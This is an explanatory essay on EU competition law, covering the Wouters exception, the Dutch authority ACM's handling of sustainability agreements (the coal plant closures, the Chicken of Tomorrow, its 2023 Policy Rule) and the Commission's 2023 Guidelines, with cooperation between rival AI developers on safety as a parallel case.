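# Sustainability agreements, the Wouters exception and cooperation on AI safety in EU competition law

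## What does EU law forbid rivals to agree, and what did Wouters change?

Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids rival firms to restrict competition by agreement, and a good motive does not by itself exempt them. The European Court of Justice decided in *J. C. J. Wouters, J. W. Savelbergh and Price Waterhouse Belastingadviseurs BV* (2002) that a restriction can fall outside this ban if it is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate public-interest aim. The case was about Dutch lawyers who wanted to go into partnership with accountants, and the rule is known as the Wouters exception. Scholars and authorities have argued for years over whether firms can rely on it for sustainability agreements, which pursue an environmental or social objective. The same question arises for AI safety cooperation, which covers agreements or exchanges by which rival AI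 developers try to reduce the risks of their systems.

### The first-mover problem

Suppose five firms make wood paint with a cheap solvent that ends up in rivers, and a cleaner solvent would add €1 to the cost of a tin. Each firm would switch if the other four did. A firm that switched alone would have to charge more or earn less, and would probably lose sales to the other four, so none of them switches. AI developers can face the same problem. A company might be willing to test a new model for three more months if its competitors also waited, but if it waits alone, customers may go to whichever company releases first. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, report that people who work on AI governance fear this kind of race.

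The first-mover problem does not arise if enough buyers would pay an extra euro for the cleaner paint, because one firm could then switch alone and profit. Hua and Belfield think something similar holds for AI, at least in part, because companies already compete on how responsible they are, and those that fall short can suffer commercially. A firm that pleads the first-mover problem therefore has to show that its customers would not reward it for going first.

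Where a firm really would lose sales by switching before its rivals, the obvious remedy is for all of them to agree to switch on the same day, but such an agreement is close to what the Treaty forbids. In *CD Tondela and Others* (2026), a case about Portuguese football clubs, the European Court of Justice repeated that Article 101(1) prohibits coordination which "deliberately substitutes practical cooperation between undertakings for the risks of competition", and those risks include losing sales to a rival who does not follow.

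### The ban, the exemption and the price of a mistake

Article 101(1) covers agreements between undertakings, decisions by associations of undertakings, and concerted practices (coordination that falls short of an agreement). An undertaking is any entity that offers goods or services on a market. In *ROGON GmbH & Co. KG, MVI Management GmbH, DC v Deutscher Fußball-Bund* (2026), a dispute over rules for football agents, the European Court of Justice restated that an entity can be an undertaking whatever its legal form and even if it does not seek a profit. A non-profit laboratory that sells access to its models would therefore count. According to Hua and Belfield, the rules can apply to any foreign company with activities or customers in the EU.

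The coordination must be capable of affecting trade between Member States, and its object or effect must be to prevent, restrict or distort competition. The Treaty's examples include fixing prices, sharing markets, and limiting "production, markets, technical development, or investment". Both invented agreements come close to the last of these.

An agreement can restrict competition by its object or by its effect. The European Court of Justice set out the order of analysis in *European Superleague Company* (2023), which concerned the power of football's governing bodies to block a rival competition. An authority looks first at the object. It examines the agreement's content, its economic and legal context, and its objective aims in relation to competition. If these show that the agreement is by its very nature sufficiently harmful to competition, it is a restriction by object and the authority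 need not prove any effects. The Court interprets this category narrowly. Its core is price-fixing, limits on production capacity and the allocation of customers. The parties cannot escape it merely by showing that they meant no harm or had a legitimate goal.

Everything else is at most a restriction by effect. To establish one, the authority has to define the market, work out how competition would have operated without the agreement, and show an appreciable actual or potential effect. Which category the paint makers' agreement falls into depends on its terms. If they agree on the solvent and also agree to raise the price of a tin by €1, they are fixing prices. If they agree only on the solvent, and each remains free to set its own price, an authority would need a fuller justification for calling the agreement a restriction by object.

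An agreement that breaches Article 101(1), by object or by effect, can still be lawful under the exemption in Article 101(3) if it meets all four conditions. It must produce efficiency gains, by improving production or distribution or by promoting technical or economic progress. Users must receive a fair share of the benefit. Every restriction in the agreement must be indispensable to the gains, and the agreement may not let the parties eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products. The Court interpreted the first two conditions quite strictly in *Superleague*. Efficiency gains must be appreciable, objective advantages in the markets concerned, and large enough to compensate for the harm to competition. Advantages that the firms themselves draw from the agreement do not count. The benefit must reach all users in those markets, from traders to end consumers.

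Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2002), which governs how authorities enforce the ban, whoever alleges an infringement must prove it. (The Regulation refers to Article 81 and *Wouters* to Article 85, which are older numbers for Article 101.) A party that relies on Article 101(3) must then show, with convincing arguments and evidence, that it meets every condition. In *Superleague*, the European Court of Justice accepts that the party may have met this burden if the other side has no convincing reply. The Regulation also gave national authorities and courts the power to apply Article 101(3) directly, replacing a system in which firms notified their agreements to the European Commission. Firms now have to assess their own agreements and bear the consequences of any mistakes.

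That result can be expensive. Hua and Belfield put the maximum fine at 10% of worldwide turnover. The ECBA, an association of European criminal defence lawyers, adds that the relevant turnover is that of the preceding business year and that the Commission can choose any sum from nil up to the cap. Customers and others who suffered a loss can claim damages too, and Hua and Belfield warn that these claims can dwarf the fine. Their example is a British action against Mastercard, which in 2021 sought £14 billion on behalf of 46 million consumers after a Commission decision that had imposed no fine at all. (That was the sum claimed; no court had awarded it.)

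A forbidden agreement is also automatically void under Article 101(2). This may be the most awkward consequence for an agreement meant to solve the first-mover problem. Each paint maker agreed to switch because it expected the others to switch too. If one quietly goes back to the old solvent, the other four have no contract to enforce.

### The lawyers and the accountants

The *Wouters* case began when two Dutch lawyers, Mr Wouters and Mr Savelbergh, wanted to enter into partnership with the accountancy firms Arthur Andersen and Price Waterhouse. According to the European Court of Justice's press release, *The Netherlands rules prohibiting multi-disciplinary partnerships between members of the Bar* (2002), the local supervisory boards of the Bar refused them permission under a 1993 regulation that the Bar of the Netherlands had itself adopted. Lawyers could form partnerships with notaries,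 tax consultants and patent agents, but not with accountants. The applicants suspected a commercial motive. They said the Bar had tightened its rules in 1991, when it received its first request for a partnership with an accountant, and that its General Dean had compared such a partnership to the marriage of a mouse and an elephant.

The Bar was an association of undertakings because its members sell legal services for a fee and bear the financial risk, they alone elect its governing bodies, and the statute required the Bar only to regulate in the interest of "the proper practice of the profession", without setting public-interest criteria. The European Court of Justice contrasted this with a State that defines those criteria itself and keeps the final decision. When a State does this, the rules remain State measures, and the competition rules for undertakings do not apply to them.

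The Court then found that the ban restricted competition and was liable to limit production and technical development. Lawyers and accountants have complementary skills, so a joint firm could offer clients a wider range of services, perhaps more cheaply because of its scale. There was a reasonable argument that the ban protected competition, because five firms dominated accountancy and the number of competitors in legal services might fall if those firms could absorb law firms without limit. But the Bar could have guarded against that with a less extreme measure than an absolute ban that applied whatever the size of the firms.

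Instead of turning to Article 101(3), then numbered 85(3), as one would expect, the Court held that an agreement that restricts the parties' freedom of action does not necessarily fall within the prohibition. One must first consider the overall context of the decision and its objectives, and then ask whether the restrictive effects are inherent in pursuing those objectives.

A Dutch lawyer's essential duties were to act independently and in the client's sole interest, to avoid conflicts of interest, and to keep strict professional secrecy. Accountants examined and certified clients' accounts for the benefit of third parties, and had no comparable duty of secrecy. The Bar was entitled to think that a lawyer might be unable to advise a client independently and in confidence from inside an organisation that also had to certify the financial results of that advice. The Dutch rule was not unlawful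 merely because other Member States allowed partnerships between lawyers and accountants. Since the Bar "could reasonably have considered" the regulation necessary for the proper practice of the profession, there was no infringement.

The Court found that milder rules could have kept enough law firms in the market, but accepted that the Bar was entitled to doubt whether such rules would protect independence and secrecy. The two findings are consistent because they concern different aims. More important for what followed, the Court never asked whether clients were better off on balance. Clients lost the convenience of using a single firm, and possibly some money, and nobody had to show that they gained as much in return.

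### From lawyers to swimmers, and the test today

*Wouters* concerned a regulated profession, but four years later the European Court of Justice applied its rule to sport in *David Meca-Medina and Igor Majcen v Commission of the European Communities* (2006). Two long-distance swimmers had come first and second in a World Cup race in Brazil and then tested positive for nandrolone, an anabolic steroid. Their urine contained 9.7 and 3.9 nanogrammes per millilitre, above the limit of 2. They received four-year suspensions, which an arbitration court later cut to two years. They complained to the Commission that the limit was unscientific because eating boar meat could push an innocent athlete over it.

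A lower court had thought anti-doping rules were purely sporting and so outside competition law. The Court of Justice disagreed and applied the *Wouters* reasoning. The rules pursued the legitimate aim of fair and healthy sport, and penalties were inherent in enforcing them. But an unjustified penalty could shut an athlete out of competition, so the rules could go no further than necessary. The Court assessed the limit against the science at the time. Across all the published studies, the average natural level of the substance was one-twentieth of the limit, and the highest was nearly a third below it. It had not been shown that most scientists then accepted the point about boar meat, and the swimmers lost.

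The test now has three parts, which the European Court of Justice restated in *ROGON* on 9 July 2026:

1. The agreement pursues one or more legitimate objectives in the public interest that are not in themselves anticompetitive.
2. The specific means are genuinely necessary for that purpose.
3. If those means inherently restrict competition, the restriction does not go beyond what is necessary, in particular by eliminating all competition.

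A court checks the second and third parts by asking whether the measure is suitable for achieving its aim, whether a less restrictive measure would work as well, and whether the harm to competition is out of proportion to the public interest. On paper at least, this leaves less room for the judgment of the body that made the rule than the 2002 wording, "could reasonably have considered", did. Whoever relies on the exception must prove that it applies, as the European Court of Justice confirmed in *CD Tondela*. The exception is not available for restrictions by object.

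### What the exception adds

The Wouters exception is easy to confuse with an older and less controversial rule, under which ancillary restraints also fall outside Article 101(1). An ancillary restraint is a restriction that is objectively necessary to carry out a wider, lawful agreement. The standard example is the sale of a business, where the seller promises not to compete with the buyer for a few years. Without that promise, the seller could take back the customers the buyer has just paid for. The promise is lawful because the sale is lawful and would not work without it, and it doesn't need a public-interest aim. If the five paint makers built a joint plant to recycle solvent, a commitment to send their waste there might qualify as ancillary. Their agreement to give up the old solvent would not, because it is not part of a wider agreement.

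Article 101(3) exempts an agreement that breaches Article 101(1), whereas an agreement within the Wouters exception does not breach Article 101(1). The European Court of Justice remarked in *Superleague* that the conditions of Article 101(3) are stricter than those of the Wouters exception. But Article 101(3) is more widely available, because restrictions by object can qualify for it but not for the exception.

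Suppose the five firms sell ten million tins of the paint a year, so that buyers pay €10 million more after the switch. Suppose also that cleaner rivers are worth €30 million a year to the people who live along them. Buyers of the paint make up a tenth of those people, so they receive €3 million of that benefit. Society as a whole gains €20 million a year, but the buyers are €7 million worse off. If only the benefits to buyers count under Article 101(3), the agreement fails the requirement that consumers receive a fair share.

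Under the Wouters exception, the firms would have to show that clean rivers are a legitimate public-interest aim, that a joint switch is suitable for achieving it, and that nothing less restrictive, such as a label that lets customers choose the cleaner tin, would do as well. They would not have to show that buyers receive a fair share. The extra €10 million would presumably still count at the last step of this test, as part of the harm to competition, but the firms could set it against the public interest in clean rivers, not just the €3 million that flows back to their own customers.

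This assumes that five paint makers can use the exception at all. The rules in *Wouters* and *Meca-Medina* came from bodies that govern a profession or a sport, and the Commission does not accept in its 2023 Guidelines that ordinary competitors with an environmental aim are in the same position.

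## How has the Dutch competition authority treated agreements with environmental aims?

The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) enforces Article 101 together with Section 6 of the Dutch Competition Act, a national version of the same ban. From 2013 it assessed real agreements that resembled the paint makers' agreement. It rejected the two best known, a plan to close coal-fired power plants and a welfare standard for supermarket chicken, because buyers would have paid more and received too little in return. ACM then spent years trying to allow more environmental agreements, using Article 101(3) and its discretion not to pursue cases rather than the Wouters exception.

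### The coal plants

In September 2013 Dutch employers, trade unions, environmental organisations and public authorities signed the Energy Agreement for Sustainable Growth. It provided that power companies would close five 1980s coal plants, three at the start of 2016 and two in July 2017. The companies' trade association, Energie-Nederland, asked ACM whether competition law allowed this. ACM answered three weeks later in a Dutch-language note, *Analyse van de Autoriteit Consument en Markt* (2013).

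The closures were part of a wider pact, but the producers had worked out the plan among themselves before Energie-Nederland brought it into the negotiations. ACM therefore treated the plan as an agreement between competitors and counted only the advantages that followed directly from it. The five plants made up about 10% of Dutch generating capacity. If they closed, plants with higher running costs would have to start up sooner to meet the same demand, and the wholesale price would rise. Energie-Nederland objected that the companies had only 7% of a north-west European market, and that the Netherlands had too much capacity anyway. ACM replied that markets for electricity production were still national, and that its calculations showed a price rise despite the spare capacity. It provisionally concluded that the plan fell under Article 101(1), so the companies needed the exemption in Article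 101(3).

To see whether they qualified, ACM had ECN, a Dutch energy research centre, model the years 2016 to 2021. The closures would raise the wholesale price by about 0.9% on average, costing Dutch electricity users a total of €75 million a year. Annual emissions would fall by 1.5 million kilograms of nitrogen oxides, 2 million kilograms of sulphur dioxide, 100,000 kilograms of fine particles and 4.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. There would be no further gain after 2021, because ECN expected the plants to have closed by then for commercial reasons.

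Clean air has no market price, so ACM valued the reductions at shadow prices, which are estimates of what a reduction is worth to society. The Netherlands had national ceilings for nitrogen oxides and sulphur dioxide, so every kilogram that the coal plants did not emit saved the country the cost of cutting emissions some other way. ACM put that saving at €9.40 a kilogram for nitrogen oxides and €5.40 for sulphur dioxide. Fine particles had no ceiling, so ACM based their price, €44.30 a kilogram, on the harm they do to health and life expectancy. The annual benefits came to €14.1 million for nitrogen oxides, €10.8 million for sulphur dioxide and €4.4 million for fine particles, and ACM rounded the total to €30 million.

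ACM gave no value to the reduction in carbon dioxide emissions. Power plants need allowances to emit carbon dioxide under the EU emissions trading system, and other firms could use any allowances the coal companies no longer needed. As ACM explained in its press release, the emissions would only move elsewhere. Other firms in Europe would spend less on cutting their own emissions, but hardly any of that saving would reach Dutch electricity users. Energie-Nederland suggested that cheaper allowances might lead the authorities to issue fewer of them later, which would have been a real gain for the climate, but ACM thought this too uncertain to count.

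The benefits came to less than half the costs, so the agreement failed. ACM did not assess whether the closures were indispensable, though it suggested that the companies look for a less restrictive plan with a smaller effect on prices. Energie-Nederland and its consultants, Ecorys, disputed several assumptions. ACM replied that the parties to the Energy Agreement had used the same model, and that the remaining uncertainty could not count in the companies' favour because they had to prove their case.

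The result depends heavily on whose benefits are counted, as the table below shows. The first two rows use figures from ACM's analysis. The third is an illustration that assumes savings of €10 per tonne of carbon dioxide for firms elsewhere in Europe.

| Benefits counted | Benefit (€ million a year) | Cost to Dutch electricity users | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner air in the Netherlands | 30 | 75 | −45 |
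| Cleaner air, plus the €18 million that Ecorys expected the State to save on renewable-energy subsidies | 48 | 75 | −27 |
| Cleaner air, plus savings for firms elsewhere in Europe | 77 | 75 | +2 |

Total emissions are the same in all three rows, but the result changes once the savings abroad are worth more than about €9.60 a tonne. ACM refused to count the subsidies because their link with the closures was too indirect.

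Critics complained that ACM had ignored most of the advantages of the Energy Agreement. Henk Don, a member of its board, replied in a Dutch newspaper article, *Private arrangement in Energy Agreement to withdraw production capacity from the market* (2013), that ACM had assessed whether the closures compensated the people who would pay for them, not whether they were good for society. The conditions of the exemption were strict, he wrote, so that producers could not harm their buyers in the name of a public interest they had chosen themselves. He considered weighing the buyers' losses against other people's gains a political decision, for which the government could use legislation. According to a government letter in the papers of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the organisations behind the Energy Agreement accepted ACM's conditions and began looking for an alternative.

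### The Chicken of Tomorrow

In January 2013, Parliament asked for more room for agreements on animal welfare and the environment. The minister responded with the *Decision of the Minister of Economic Affairs of May 6, 2014* (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, 2014). It required ACM, when applying the exemption, to include long-term benefits for consumers, to recognise that a firm which went first could lose sales or profits, and to consider whether the parties would still compete on things other than sustainability. ACM could therefore count benefits further in the future, but still only those to consumers. It explained how it would apply these instructions in its *Vision document on Competition and Sustainability*.

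The Chicken of Tomorrow was an agreement between producers, suppliers and retailers on a minimum standard for the chicken in Dutch supermarkets. According to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Valuing Sustainability* (2015), the birds would belong to slower-growing breeds and live for 45 days instead of 40. Barns would hold 19 birds per square metre instead of 21 and have more hours of darkness. The standard also included some environmental requirements. By 2020 the supermarkets were to sell no other fresh chicken, so shoppers would no longer be able to buy the cheaper kind there.

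ACM had no official price for extending a chicken's life by five days, so it tried to estimate what the change was worth to consumers who bought the meat. It used conjoint analysis, which it later outlined in a January 2021 draft of its *Guidelines Sustainability agreements*. Researchers ask people to make hypothetical choices between products and infer from the answers how much they value each feature. If a shopper picks a slower-growing chicken at €8 over an ordinary one at €7, but switches to the ordinary one when the gap reaches €2, the slower growth is worth between €1 and €2 to that shopper. ACM concluded in 2015 that consumers did not value the whole package enough to make up for its cost, and the agreement did not qualify for the exemption.

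The draft guidelines contain a hypothetical case that works in the same way. Five slaughterhouses with 80% of Dutch pork sales agree to sell only meat from pigs that have had better living conditions. Pork becomes 10% more expensive at first, and the increase falls to a little under 5% after ten years. Consumers are willing to pay 3% more on average. The agreement fails because even in the tenth year the price increase is larger than what consumers are willing to pay for the extra welfare.

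This method counts the chickens' welfare only as far as shoppers will pay for it, although the chickens benefit most. It leaves out people who never eat chicken but care a lot about how farmers keep chickens. Shoppers' answers may also change over time. The economist Inderst, who reanalysed ACM's data, argues that an agreement can help to create a social norm, so that as more people buy the sustainable product, others become willing to pay more for it. A survey taken before the agreement would then underestimate what the agreement is worth afterwards.

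Later events gave ACM's decision some support. ACM's follow-up study, *Welfare of today's chicken and that of the 'Chicken of Tomorrow'*, found that supermarkets and producers had started their own initiatives after 2015. The faster-growing breeds had practically disappeared from the shelves, and welfare standards were higher than the agreement would have required. The market share of chicken with an independent label almost doubled between 2014 and 2018. ACM was checking its own decision, and nobody knows what would have happened to the standard if the agreement had gone ahead. Still, the study makes the first-mover problem harder to argue, because the companies separately exceeded the standards they had proposed to adopt jointly.

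### From the buyers to society as a whole

On 9 July 2020 ACM published the first draft of its *Guidelines Sustainability agreements*. The draft still required most agreements to compensate buyers in full, but proposed an exception for what ACM calls environmental-damage agreements. ACM would compare the cost of these agreements to buyers with their benefit to the whole of Dutch society. It received 27 responses, most of them positive, and published a second draft in January 2021.

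The second draft defined environmental damage as harm to the environment that comes from making or using a product and is not reflected in its price, such as greenhouse gas emissions or the waste of raw materials. To benefit from the new approach, an agreement had to reduce such damage and help efficiently in meeting a national or international standard or a concrete policy goal. An agreement on cleaner production that aimed higher than the official goal did not qualify. Nor did agreements on animal welfare, working conditions or human rights, whatever the government's policy on them.

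ACM thought it fair to leave buyers partly uncompensated because their demand for the product creates the problem and they enjoy the cleaner environment along with everyone else. In the *Accompanying memo to the second draft version of the Guidelines on Sustainability Agreements*, ACM added that an act of government or parliament makes the shortfall legitimate. This partly answers the worry Don expressed in 2013, since the companies would be helping to carry out a public goal they had not chosen themselves.

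In April 2021 ACM's chairman, Martijn Snoep, explained the difference with an example in *Sustainability and Cooperation* (Snoep, 2021). Two companies sell 100 units to 100 consumers in a society of 400 people. Each unit causes €1 of pollution, which the companies could prevent for 40 cents. If they agree to do so, buyers pay €40 more in total and society gains €100. The buyers are a quarter of society, so their share of the gain is €25, which leaves them €15 worse off. The agreement therefore fails under the Commission's approach, although society as a whole is €60 better off.

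For any agreement, let *C* be the extra cost to buyers, *B* the benefit to society, and *s* the fraction of *B* that reaches the buyers. Full compensation requires *sB* to be at least *C*, while ACM's proposal required only that *B* be at least *C*. The two tests give different results when *B*/*C* is at least 1 but less than 1/*s*. The fewer people buy the product, the more agreements fall within this range. In Snoep's example *B*/*C* is 2.5 and 1/*s* is 4, and for the paint makers the figures are 3 and 10, so both agreements pass ACM's test but fail the full compensation test.

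The new test would probably not have saved either of the agreements that ACM had rejected. Nearly everybody in the Netherlands buys electricity, so in the coal case the buyers and Dutch society were almost the same people, and the €30 million benefit was less than the €75 million cost for both. Only counting benefits outside the country, or assessing the carbon dioxide reductions differently, could have made up the difference. In ACM's own example of an agreement that would pass, five manufacturers go carbon-neutral and prices rise by 7%, but these manufacturers, unlike the coal plants, are outside the emissions trading system. The chicken standard was mainly about animal welfare, for which ACM kept the old test. Under the second draft, ACM could have counted the environmental benefits of such a mixed agreement for society as a whole, but the other benefits only for buyers.

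Some critics of the proposal wanted ACM to include more kinds of agreement, while others predicted a slippery slope. Economists worried that companies would agree on changes they could have made alone. Snoep answered that the exception was narrow and that the agreement still had to be indispensable. He admitted that regulation would be the better remedy in principle, but thought the 2030 and 2050 climate goals left no time to wait for it. ACM changed the second draft to stress that firms often become more sustainable without any agreement. It also added a rule that an environmental-damage agreement may not cost users more than an upcoming government measure with a similar aim.

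In a 2021 memo, *What is a fair share for consumers in Article 101(3) TFEU?*, ACM drew three conclusions from the judgments in *GlaxoSmithKline* (2009) and *MasterCard* (2014). First, benefits in another market count towards compensating buyers harmed by an agreement, in particular if largely the same people receive them. Second, benefits to other consumers can also count towards the fair share that consumers receive overall. Third, the harmed buyers do not need full compensation, so long as they receive appreciable objective advantages.

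Snoep also pointed out that the Treaty requires a "fair share" of the benefit without defining it. The Commission had itself counted benefits to society when it approved an agreement on washing machines in 2000. ACM's reading of the text is a reasonable one, but no court had adopted it for an environmental agreement. It became harder to defend at the end of 2023, when the Court of Justice said in *Superleague* that the advantages must arise in the markets concerned and reach all the users there.

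### What ACM said about Wouters

ACM has not built its policy on the Wouters exception, although the exception might seem better suited to benefits for people who don't buy the products concerned, since it doesn't require that consumers receive a fair share. In the coal analysis, ACM went from Article 101(1) to Article 101(3) without asking whether the restriction was inherent in pursuing a legitimate aim.

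ACM had raised the possibility two months earlier in a draft position paper, *Competition & Sustainability* (2013). The paper cited *Wouters* and *Meca-Medina*, and noted that some scholars wanted to extend the principle to sustainability initiatives. ACM did not rule this out, but thought that nobody had explored the question enough for it to say how the principle would apply. The first draft guidelines of 2020 did not mention the exception. Several respondents pointed this out, and some thought the "Wouters-route" more suitable than Article 101(3). ACM replied that it had considered the doctrine and found it too undeveloped to comment on.

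The second draft contains one paragraph on the Wouters exception, and ACM's position is much the same as in 2013. ACM "does not rule out" that the case law covers sustainability agreements, but considers it too unclear to interpret. An endnote lists four judgments, all on rules made by professional bodies or a sports federation. Another reason ACM gives for preferring Article 101(3) is that its four conditions allow the authority to weigh benefits against harm to competition in an orderly way.

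Waiting for the doctrine to develop is somewhat circular, because the courts can develop it only when an authority or a company relies on it in a case. But ACM's caution probably did the companies little harm. The coal companies had agreed to close a tenth of the country's generating capacity, which looks like a restriction by object, and such restrictions fall outside the exception. The Chicken of Tomorrow looks like a better candidate, since the parties agreed on a product standard and animal welfare is a plausible public-interest aim. They would still have had to show that no less restrictive measure, such as a label, would work as well. ACM's later findings about labelled chicken suggest that this would have been difficult.

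ACM's society-wide test achieved much of what the *Wouters* exception offers without relying on it. ACM could count benefits to people who are not buyers, as a court can under *Wouters*. But it also required a public standard or policy goal and a calculation showing that the benefits exceed the costs, neither of which the exception expressly requires.

### The Policy Rule of 2023

ACM had always wanted the rest of Europe to adopt the same approach, so it left the 2021 guidelines in draft and used them only to set its own priorities. The Commission published new Guidelines in June 2023 but did not follow ACM on compensating buyers. On 4 October 2023, ACM replaced its drafts with a Policy Rule on its oversight of sustainability agreements.

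ACM explains in its announcement of the rule, *Businesses can collaborate in order to achieve sustainability goals*, that a guidance document contains its interpretation of the law, whereas a policy rule sets out how it will use its powers. In the drafts, ACM had maintained that certain agreements were lawful under Article 101(3) even though buyers received less than full compensation. In the Policy Rule, it generally follows the Commission's interpretation and adds two situations in which it will not take enforcement action, which it says does not alter the legal framework. The rule therefore rests on Article 101(3) and enforcement discretion, and does not use the Wouters exception.

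In the first situation, companies may agree to comply with a national or European sustainability rule that already binds them but is not fully implemented or enforced. ACM gives waste recycling as an example. Suppose the law already bans the paint makers' old solvent, but inspectors rarely visit. A firm that obeys loses sales to firms that don't. If all five agree to obey, they give up only the advantage they could have gained by breaking the law.

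An agreement of this kind can still contain terms that go too far. ACM's 2020 draft has an example about wood processors that hold 90% of the Dutch market. They agree to buy only from regions where the timber trade respects local law, and they manage a joint list of approved regions. ACM accepted the list, a common label, and a fund to pay for inspections, but it rejected two other terms. The first would have published the names of the processors' suppliers, which could have shown each processor where its rivals bought their wood. It was enough to send the names to the central organisation. The second would have added a fixed surcharge to the selling price, which was unnecessary because each processor could decide for itself whether to pass on its costs.

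ACM kept part of its earlier idea for the second situation, the environmental-damage agreement. Such an agreement must contribute efficiently to an environmental goal, such as reducing carbon dioxide emissions. According to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Sustainability and Competition* (2023), ACM will stop after an initial investigation if that investigation makes it plausible that the agreement is necessary for the environmental benefits and that these benefits sufficiently outweigh the possible harm to competition. Consumers in the relevant market must also receive an appreciable and objective part of the advantages, and enough competition must remain.

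In Snoep's example, society gains €100, well above the €40 that buyers pay, and the buyers' own €25 would presumably count as an appreciable part. ACM would then not investigate the two companies further. It probably would investigate if the buyers received only €1 of the €100, although the 2021 draft would have accepted that agreement if it had the environmental goal and met the other conditions. The bigger change is that, under the Policy Rule, companies that pass get ACM's assurance that it will not investigate further, instead of its opinion that their agreement is lawful, which the draft would have given them.

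### The informal opinions

Companies can also ask ACM for an informal view of a plan. Under the second draft, ACM would base this view on public information and what the companies submitted, without doing its own investigation. If it saw no major risks and the agreement later turned out to be unlawful, it would ask for changes rather than impose a fine. The Policy Rule keeps informal guidance, and ACM has continued to publish its opinions up to July 2026.

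One opinion, from 2022, dealt with illegal pesticides in garden retail. A shop cannot easily check on its own how growers have treated its plants, and a less careful competitor saves the money that checking costs. An agreement to keep illegal products out of the supply chain does not take a lawful choice away from anyone. It is similar to the wood processors' agreement and very different from an agreement to stop selling something that customers may legally buy. ACM published an assessment of the initiative's impact in February 2025.

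Other companies have asked about more practical forms of cooperation, under which they can still compete on price. In October 2023, on the day it published the Policy Rule, ACM was positive about a plan by waste collectors to encourage recycling. In July 2024 it saw room for companies to work together on recycling coffee capsules, and a month later it allowed banks to collaborate on sustainability reports. In January 2026 it let brick manufacturers set up a joint deposit system for pallets.

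A commentary published by Conventus Law calls the cases that ACM assessed under its drafts "not very spectacular or ground-breaking from a competition law perspective". The criticism seems fair, because if the parties would have been within the law anyway, their cases can't show that the society-wide test made a difference. ACM wrote in both drafts that many of the initiatives it sees are compatible with competition law, sometimes after small adjustments. In these cases, companies mostly got reassurance from ACM, which has some value when a mistake can cost 10% of turnover.

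These opinions are also weak evidence of how many useful agreements the law prevents. Companies choose whether to approach ACM, and those with a plan that would clearly raise prices may prefer not to. Plans that companies drop on a lawyer's advice before approaching ACM would not appear in its list.

### What a promise not to investigate leaves open

ACM can decide how to use its own staff and fining power, but Article 101 also gives rights to others. Suppose the five paint makers sell in the Netherlands and Germany, agree to switch to the cleaner solvent, and satisfy every condition for an environmental-damage agreement, so ACM closes its file. The firms still face several risks if the agreement infringes Article 101 because buyers pay €10 million more a year and receive only €3 million in benefits.

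A customer can sue for damages, and the judge then has to decide whether the agreement qualified for the exemption. ACM's reasons might carry some weight as an opinion, but its decision not to investigate does not settle the question. The damages could be large. If the coal companies had closed their plants under a promise not to investigate, electricity users could have cited ACM's estimate that the closures would cost them €75 million a year in higher prices.

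The agreement may also be void under Article 101(2), and ACM's promise cannot make it enforceable. If one paint maker went back to the old solvent and the other four sued to enforce the agreement, it could still argue that the agreement is void.

The Commission and the German authority can open their own cases. Neither has promised to follow ACM, and the Commission expects full compensation for the buyers as a group. Respondents told ACM in 2020 that international companies would find it hard to use the Dutch approach without knowing whether the Commission and the European courts supported it. Snoep said in 2023 that one reason for moving closer to the Commission was that many of these agreements can affect trade between Member States. An agreement confined to the Netherlands is less likely to interest authorities elsewhere, but it may still come under Article 101 if it affects trade between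 Member States, and Dutch courts apply the national ban in any case.

ACM itself may change its view of an agreement. The government told the Tweede Kamer (2013) that the coal analysis was provisional and did not bind ACM in deciding whether to open a formal investigation. ACM's later promises are firmer, since it has published the conditions on which it will not impose a fine, but they still depend on the facts. If the cleaner solvent does less for the rivers than the paint makers claimed, or a cheaper alternative appears that makes their agreement unnecessary, ACM can ask them to change it.

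## Why does the European Commission refuse to apply Wouters to sustainability agreements?

ACM stopped defending its own reading of Article 101(3) in 2023, after the Commission had published a stricter one. The Commission's reading is in chapter 9 of its *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023), which explains how it will assess sustainability agreements. *The European Commission's new Guidelines on Sustainability Agreements* (Little, Berg and colleagues, 2023) recounts that the Commission had a chapter on environmental agreements in its 2001 guidelines and left it out in 2010. The new chapter also covers social aims such as labour rights. *Green Rules, Fragmented Fields* (Galli and Santoni, 2026) points out that the chapter binds only the Commission, so courts and national authorities are free to disagree with it.

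### The sentence in paragraph 521

The European Commission's refusal to apply the Wouters exception rests on one sentence in paragraph 521. There the Commission writes that restrictive agreements cannot escape the ban "simply by referring to a sustainability objective". In paragraph 548 of its March 2022 draft, it had written that they could not escape the ban "for the sole reason that they are necessary for the pursuit of" such an objective (quoted in Little, Berg and colleagues, 2022, *The European Commission's Draft Guidelines on Sustainability Agreements*).

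This small change in wording matters because necessity is most of what the *Wouters* exception requires. Under the draft, a firm could have proved that its restriction was necessary for a legitimate aim and still have come under the ban. In the final version, the Commission rejects only the much weaker argument that mentioning a good cause is enough, which nobody who relies on *Wouters* has to make. The Commission also added a footnote that cites *Wouters* and *Meca-Medina* and acknowledges that a restriction may fall outside Article 101(1) if it is inherent in pursuing a legitimate objective and proportionate to it. If the sentence and its footnote are taken literally, the paint makers could still use the exception.

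Little and colleagues nevertheless read both versions as a refusal to apply *Wouters* generally to sustainability agreements. The rest of the chapter supports their reading. Once the Commission finds that an agreement restricts competition, it goes straight to the four conditions of Article 101(3), and none of its five worked examples relies on the exception. It is therefore fair to call the Commission's approach a refusal, though a company could still quote the footnote in court. Whether the Court's case law agrees with the Guidelines is a separate question.

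### The Commission's reasons

The European Commission gives no reason for the sentence in paragraph 521. In the paragraphs just before it, the Commission states that governments should deal with pollution and similar problems primarily through public policy and regulation, with agreements between firms second. An agreement may be unnecessary where pollution standards, emissions trading or taxes already address the problem. The Commission also states that sustainability agreements are not a distinct category under Article 101. These are general policy statements, and their link with *Wouters* is an inference.

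Little and colleagues draw that inference and another from Wouters itself. Dutch law had made the Bar responsible for regulating lawyers, and in the sports cases an organisation was also regulating its own activity, whereas five paint makers have no such responsibility for rivers.

Another reason follows from the structure of Article 101, although the Commission does not give it. Applying the exception to sustainability agreements would make the fair-share condition easy to avoid. Firms whose agreement mostly benefits people other than their buyers, as the paint makers' does, would rely on *Wouters* instead of Article 101(3), and the Commission's detailed guidance on consumer benefits would have little purpose.

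Galli and Santoni report two broader objections to lenient treatment of sustainability agreements, which also apply to *Wouters*. First, many authorities and courts enforce Article 101, and they could reach very different results if each had to weigh aims as vague as sustainability. Second, poorer consumers may no longer be able to afford the product, and the critics think the democratic process should decide who bears the cost. Don made much the same argument about the Dutch coal plants in 2013.

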